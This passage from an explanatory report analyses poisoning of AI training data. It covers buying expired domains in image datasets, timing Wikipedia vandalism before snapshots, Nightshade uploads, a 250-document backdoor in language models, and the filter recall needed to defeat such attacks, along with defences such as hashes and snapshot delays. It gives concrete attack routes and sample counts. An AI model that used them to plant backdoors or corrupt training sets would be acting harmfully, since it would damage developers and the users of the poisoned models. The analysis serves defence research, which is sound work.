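| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 232,000 |

The largest dataset has the smallest share of images for sale, yet an attacker can buy over a thousand times as many images there as in PubFig for the same money. PubFig's share is higher partly because it is older, so more of its domains have had time to expire. Dataset growth clearly helps an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned images.

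Buying expired domains helps an attacker less with concept corruption. Someone who bought domains without regard to their subject would control about 0.05% of LAION-400M's dog pictures, the same share as of the whole dataset. That is far below the 2% that Nightshade needed in training from scratch, so the attacker would have to find expired sites that specialised in dogs.

Carlini and colleagues tested a much narrower attack. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in a local copy of LAION-400M to make a CLIP model misclassify one particular picture. This worked 60% of the time.

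The other route is Wikipedia, which publishes downloadable snapshots of its articles twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before the snapshot software copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the timing of past snapshots and corrections to estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They did not account for limits on editing speed or blocks on abusive accounts, which they expect would keep a real attacker below that figure. They also assumed only one attempt per article. Of the other language editions they examined, 63% were easier to poison than the English one, and the median estimate was 8.2%.

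The earlier figure of 0.27% for OLMo's pretraining data, which comes from Dolma, depends on this 6.5%. Souly and colleagues describe the 6.5% as a share of Wikipedia's tokens, but Carlini and colleagues counted articles. The 0.27% also depends on Wikipedia making up about 4% of the corpus, or more than 120 billion tokens. English Wikipedia has only about 5 billion words, so the 0.27% is probably much too high unless the developers repeated Wikipedia many times. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often give it extra weight. Without repetition, Wikipedia would be closer to 0.2% of Dolma, and the attacker's share about 0.01%.

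This correction determines whether Wikipedia alone is enough for an attack that needs 0.1% of the data, but it hardly matters for one that needs 250 documents, because 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles. Wikipedia has become a small part of modern training sets (0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3) because developers have added other material, but an attacker can still edit just as many articles.

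Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. Among the CC-3M domains that hosted more than ten images, they found one that had changed owner and now returned different pictures. A domain trader owned it and showed an advertisement in place of every image. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M, but they checked only a sample of the domains whose images had changed. Their latest copy of that dataset dates from August 2022, and they searched only for poisoning through expired domains.

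### Many uploaders supplying one count

Nightshade is a real case of people preparing poisoned data for the web. Shan and colleagues released it as an application for artists and reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They propose using it to deter developers from ignoring requests not to train on an artist's work.

A group can share the work of supplying poison samples. If an attack needs 10,000 images, 10,000 artists could each post one, whereas a single attacker would have to prepare and post them all. Shan and colleagues' version took an average of 94 seconds per image on a graphics processor. They expect developers never to collect a large portion of the released images, which is one reason they designed the attack to work with so few. If each upload had a 1% chance of inclusion, 10,000 uploads would put about 100 poison samples into a dataset.

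However, the uploads would have to target the same concept. If 250,000 people each posted one image, spread evenly over 1,000 concepts, each concept would receive 250 uploads, and only two or three of those would enter the data. If uploaders chose different substitutes for the same concept, the poisoned images would also lose some of the consistency that makes Nightshade effective. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies could coordinate, such as by agreeing on which characters to protect. Even 250,000 images on one subject would fall short of the roughly 394,000 needed for "portrait" in LAION-Aesthetic under the 2% relation.

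The number of downloads also doesn't measure how many altered images people posted or how many reached a training set. But artists can benefit without corrupting a model. If a developer detects and removes Nightshade images, the model no longer trains on those artworks, which is what the artists wanted.

### How much a filter has to remove

A developer who filters the data needs to bring the number of poison samples below the success threshold. The relevant measure is recall, the share of poison samples that the filter finds. If an attacker plants P samples and the developer can tolerate S, the filter needs a recall of at least

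1 − S/P

For the gibberish backdoor, 250 documents worked and 100 failed, so 100 is a reasonable value for S.

| Poison documents planted | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The percentage of poison left in a dataset is a poor guide to safety. If a filter removes 80% of 10,000 poison documents from a dataset of a billion, the remaining 2,000 make up only 0.0002% of the dataset, but that is still eight times the 250 that produced the backdoor.

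An attacker can compensate for a filter by planting 1/(1 − recall) times as many samples. That is about 1.9 times as many at 47% recall, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Raising recall from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the number of samples the attacker must plant, as does raising it from zero to 50%.

Shan and colleagues tested filters against Nightshade attacks that used 300 poison samples per concept. One filter removed the samples with the highest training loss, because poison is designed to conflict with what a clean model has learned. It removed 47% of the poison, leaving 159 samples, and lowered the attack success rate by less than 5 percentage points. An attack with 50 samples already succeeds about 70–80% of the time, so a useful filter would need to remove more than 83% of the 300.

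A filter that compares images with their captions found 89% of simple mismatched pairs. It would leave about 110 out of 1,000, far fewer than the 500 that had only a weak effect on SDXL. It did no better than the high-loss filter against Nightshade samples. Another method, which looked for samples with unusual effects on the model's parameters, found less than 32% of them. Replacing all the captions with automatically generated ones lowered Nightshade's success by less than 6 points, because the new captions often named the poisoned concept too.

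A filter that misses some poison can still be enough if what it misses is near the threshold. In Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiments, adding clean data weakened the effect of 500 poison samples but not of 1,500, so removing two-thirds of the 1,500 would have made the added data a much better defence.

### False positives in a growing dataset

The high-loss filter also flagged 10% of clean samples. If the poison count stays at 300 while the dataset grows, the filter removes far more clean samples for each poison sample it finds:

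| Clean samples in the dataset | Clean samples removed | Clean samples removed per poison sample found |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | about 70 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | about 700 |
| 600 million | 60 million | about 430,000 |

Shan and colleagues report that 73% of the samples this filter flagged were poison. Combined with the other two rates, this implies that the test set had fewer than two clean samples for every poison sample. In a dataset with 100,000 clean samples, only about 1.4% of the flagged samples would be poison.

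A developer that deletes everything the filter flags loses 10% of its clean data, whatever the size of the dataset. Some developers could tolerate that loss, but it falls mainly on unusual images, which Shan and colleagues say help a model handle uncommon cases.

Human review gets more expensive as the dataset grows. Someone would have to check 60 million images to confirm 141 poison samples. To keep the number of false alarms constant, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to a tenth each time the dataset grows tenfold. With the same filter, this means flagging only the most suspicious samples, which lowers recall.

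Reviewing the samples for a single concept takes much less work than reviewing the whole dataset, but the developer has to know which concept to check. In the Nightshade experiments with training from scratch, each targeted concept had an average of 2,260 related clean samples, so a 10% false-positive rate would produce only about 226 false alarms.

Defenders could look for poisoning by monitoring how often each concept appears, but most attacks would look like ordinary variation. Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random samples of 500,000 captions and found that the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% within a pair. Adding 300 poison samples changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the poisoned concepts.

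As datasets grow, checking for unusual increases in a concept's sample count should work better against some attacks and worse against others. Random variation in the count is roughly its square root. For a concept with 2,500 samples, that is about 50, the same as the number of poison samples in an attack that needs 2%. For a concept with 250,000 samples, the variation is about 500, but the same attack would need 5,000 poison samples, which would stand out. An attack that needs only a fixed number of poison samples would become harder to detect as the concept grew. News events and changing tastes also alter how often people mention a subject, and more data won't remove that variation.

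### Closing off the routes

Developers can also make poison less likely to enter a dataset without having to recognise it. To protect against expired domains, Carlini and colleagues recommend that datasets include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. The downloading software can then reject any file that differs from the original. Six of the datasets have adopted these hashes.

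The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose about 62% of the available images.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. That reduction could be enough to stop an attack that needs a fixed share of the data. But a fifth of several hundred thousand articles is still far more than 250, so the delay alone might not stop a fixed-count attack, and limits on how fast one person can edit would matter more.

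Graf and colleagues propose removing comments from web pages before the text enters a training set, or filtering them separately from the main article. Removing all comments would completely prevent attackers from poisoning the data through them, but it would also discard useful discussions. Websites could also require people to log in before commenting. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in their sample, so a change to its default settings could affect much of the web.

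Defenders could also accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, an option Carlini and colleagues mention for general web data. An attacker would then have to plant each poison sample on many sites. But the rule would also exclude much of the clean data on rare subjects, where a few poison samples can do the most damage.

Developers have an advantage in timing. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. A developer who keeps the training data can search it again whenever a better filter becomes available. If the search finds poison after training, the developer must still repair the model or retrain it.
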